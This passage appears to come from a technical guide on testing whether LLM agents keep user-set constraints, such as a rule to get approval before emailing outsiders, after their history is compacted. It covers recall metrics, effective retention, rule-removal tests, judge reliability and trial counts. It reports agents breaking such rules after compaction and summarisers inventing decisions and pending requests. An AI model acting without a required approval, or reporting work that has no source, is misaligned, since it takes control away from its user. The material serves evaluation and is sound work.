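A fuller check, which a developer runs before deployment, starts from the list of commitments that the program made while the full history was available. Trukhina and Vashkelis define two scores. Plain recall is the number of listed commitments that someone can still recover from the compressed memory, divided by the number on the list. Weighted recall gives each commitment a weight w for its importance:

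weighted recall = (sum of w over the recovered items) / (sum of w over all listed items)

The two can rank summaries differently. Here are two possible summaries of the contract session, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Record | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval rule | 5 | missing | kept |
| The user has not approved | 5 | kept | kept |
| The lawyer should get the contract | 4 | kept | kept |
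| The address is external | 4 | kept | kept |
| The assistant declined for now | 2 | kept | kept |
| The assistant will ask again | 1 | kept | missing |
| The colleague has no objection | 1 | kept | missing |
| **Plain recall** | | 6/7 = 86% | 5/7 = 71% |
| **Weighted recall** | | 17/22 = 77% | 20/22 = 91% |

Plain recall gives a higher score to the summary that lost the rule. Weighted recall ranks the summaries correctly, but when the list is long, losing the rule can barely lower the score. If there were 50 more minor records of weight 1 and Summary A kept them all, it would score 67/72, or 93%. The developer should require every protected item to survive and use the average only for the rest.

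Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest testing the measure by deliberately damaging a summary, for example by deleting an item or changing "false" to "true". All of their examples lower recall. Adding an invented commitment doesn't lower recall, so the developer also has to measure precision, the share of commitments in the summary that were on the original list.

Trukhina and Vashkelis acknowledge that scoring their own summaries was circular. They propose a round-trip test, in which a model that has never seen the original reads only the compressed text and lists the commitments it finds. A program then compares that list with the original. This would show, for instance, whether the agent can understand an abbreviation that was obvious to its author.

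### The same requests before and after compaction

According to *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), existing memory systems and benchmarks mainly ask whether the agent retains or retrieves the right evidence. To find out what it does with that evidence, a developer can give it the same request with different histories. *Lost in Context Compaction* uses four:

1. the full history with the constraint
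2. the full history without the constraint
3. the compacted history
4. a compacted history with the constraint added at the end

The second shows how often the agent does the right thing anyway, and the fourth shows the best it can do with a summary. Wang and colleagues use these as the ends of a scale, which they call effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (compliance with it added at the end − compliance without it)

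When gpt-oss-120b summarized agent sessions with Anthropic's prompt, the agent complied with the constraint 58.5% of the time. Compliance was 46.1% without the constraint and 98.3% with it in context, so effective retention was 12.4/52.2, or about 24%. The raw figure of 58.5% overstates retention because most of that compliance would have occurred without the constraint.

The difference was even larger for constraints that occurred naturally in software projects. The agents chose the compliant answer 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, although most of the constraints were missing from the compacted histories. Wang and colleagues could not calculate effective retention for these constraints because the agents had worked with them in view from the start. Deleting the sentence that stated a constraint would not have removed its influence from the rest of the history.

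The form of the request matters too. Besides using their two-answer questions, Wang and colleagues let the agent respond freely for six constraints, with working descriptions of tools such as one for sending email:

| History | Two answers to choose from | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full, without the constraint | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full, with the constraint | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Compacted | 49.3% | 31.8% |
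| Compacted, constraint added at the end | 97.0% | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agents complied much less often when they had to decide for themselves what to do than when they chose from listed options. Listing a compliant option presumably reminds the agent that it exists, and real requests don't do that. Free responses are harder to score, however, and the judge set some aside because they did not show whether the agent had complied. Compliance after compaction was between 27% and 41%, depending on how those responses are counted.

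The requests should include some that the agent ought to carry out. For the contract, the developer can reuse the requests from the comparison of the three memories and add two more, one to email a colleague inside the firm and one to email the lawyer after the user has withdrawn an approval.

### Removing and restoring a rule

If the agent fails a request after compaction, the missing rule may not be the cause. The developer can test this by adding only the rule to the failed summary and repeating the request several times. In the reverse test, the developer replaces the rule in a summary that worked with filler of about the same length. Chen's experiment with edited summaries for GLM-5.1 was this kind of test.

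If restoring the rule does not help, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in a false record of the user's approval or in the agent's willingness to obey. To help separate these causes, the developer might correct only the approval status, then add only the rule, then do both. The results show which lines need protection in practice. These may differ from the lines that logic suggests, since a careful agent might ask for approval even when its memory no longer implies that it must.

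### Turning postulates into tests

Three of the AGM postulates for giving up a belief translate into tests that a program can run on compaction.

*Inclusion* forbids anything new, so every entry in a summary needs a source in the history. To check this, Min and Chen built a system that splits the summary into entries and finds related passages in the history. A judge then estimates whether each entry contains information from a tool's output or the previous summary, and the system deletes entries that score below 0.5. In OpenClaw's summaries, the judge found no source for 3% of exact identifiers, 11% of constraints, 21% of decisions and 86% of pending user requests. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, deleting such entries raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%.

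The test has to run at every compaction because the summariser keeps adding new unsupported decisions and to-do items. Every summary contained about four of them, and only a fifth reappeared in the next summary.

Before using this filter on the contract, a developer would have to make it count the user's messages as sources. Leaving them out is reasonable in Min and Chen's tests because the user's single instruction always stays in view. In a longer conversation, the unchanged filter could delete the approval rule as an unsupported claim. Entries that pass the filter can also still be false. Entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time, and those without one 90.6%.

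*Vacuity* requires that giving up something the agent never believed changes nothing. The literal test is to ask the agent to forget a lunch order that was never in its memory and check that all seven contract records are still there. The natural counterpart for compaction is to run it on a history that already fits the space available and check that nothing disappears. Current summarisers will probably fail this second test. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 857 tokens for agent sessions of 100,000 tokens and 672 tokens for sessions of 10,000, so their length depends little on how much there is to keep.

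*Extensionality* requires equivalent wordings to produce the same result. To test this, the developer can prepare two copies of a history that differ only in whether the user says "Nothing external without my OK" or "Check with me before you email outsiders". Because the summariser's output varies from run to run, the developer needs to compact each copy many times, then compare how often the rule survives and what the agent does afterwards.

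Wording affects what current summarisers keep. In agent sessions, introducing a constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's prompt and from 24% to 38% with OpenClaw's. The added words may legitimately move the rule up the ranking, so this is not a pure test of extensionality. Translation is a closer test, and Chen found that compaction raised violations by 42 percentage points in Chinese and 22 in Spanish.

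### How far to trust the judge

Many of these checks rely on a language model's verdict. Such verdicts look good when the model only has to judge whether a summary still contains a given constraint. A person confirmed 50 verdicts from GPT-5.4, the judge Wang and colleagues used, and GPT-5.4 agreed with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries.

Other judges did worse. Chen had three models decide whether a rule had survived, and any two agreed only 62% to 83% of the time. One model reported every rule as missing, so its judgements were useless. Min and Chen's judge recognised only 64.2% of the entries that did have a source, so the filter also deletes useful entries. In one task it removed a correct note about who should receive a text message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed the task in two of three attempts.

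A judge may also give different verdicts on the same entry. When Min and Chen submitted the same 1,598 entries five times, the model that had written the summaries changed its verdict on 8.6% of them, compared with 2.1% for a specialised judging model. In three of four settings, summaries filtered by the model that wrote them were less reliable than unfiltered ones. However, a judge does not have to be large. In Slipstream, models with 2 and 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as the 9-billion-parameter agent judging its own summaries.

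Where possible, a program should check the result instead of the judge. It can compare a pinned rule with the original character by character and read the recipient's address from a tool call. The developer can then use the judge only for paraphrases and have a person check a sample of its verdicts, including cases where it found nothing wrong.

### How many trials are enough

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

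p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Chen ran each model 27 times per condition, so a model with no observed violations under pinning could still commit one in about one run out of ten. A larger experiment with five models and 270 runs also found no violations with pinning, and Chen puts the upper limit on the violation rate there at 1.4%. Likewise, a judge that agrees on 50 out of 50 summaries could still have an error rate of up to 5.8%.

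The trials must also be independent. Running the agent 299 times from one summary mostly tests that summary, so each trial needs a new compaction, preferably of a different history. A judge that is wrong 1.5% of the time will give four or five wrong verdicts in 299 trials, too many to establish a failure rate below 1%.

Small losses add up over a long task. A rule with a 97% chance of surviving each compaction has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of surviving ten. To reach 99% over ten rounds, the loss per round has to be about 0.1%, and confirming that with single compactions takes 2,995 trials with no losses. The developer can instead run 299 sessions of ten compactions each, also with no losses. This takes about the same amount of work and doesn't assume that rounds are independent, an assumption that losses in real sessions suggest is false.

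These numbers apply only to the set-up the developer tested. As GLM-5.1's failures with LangMem showed, good results may not carry over to other software, so the developer needs to rerun the trials after changing the summarising model, prompt or length limit.
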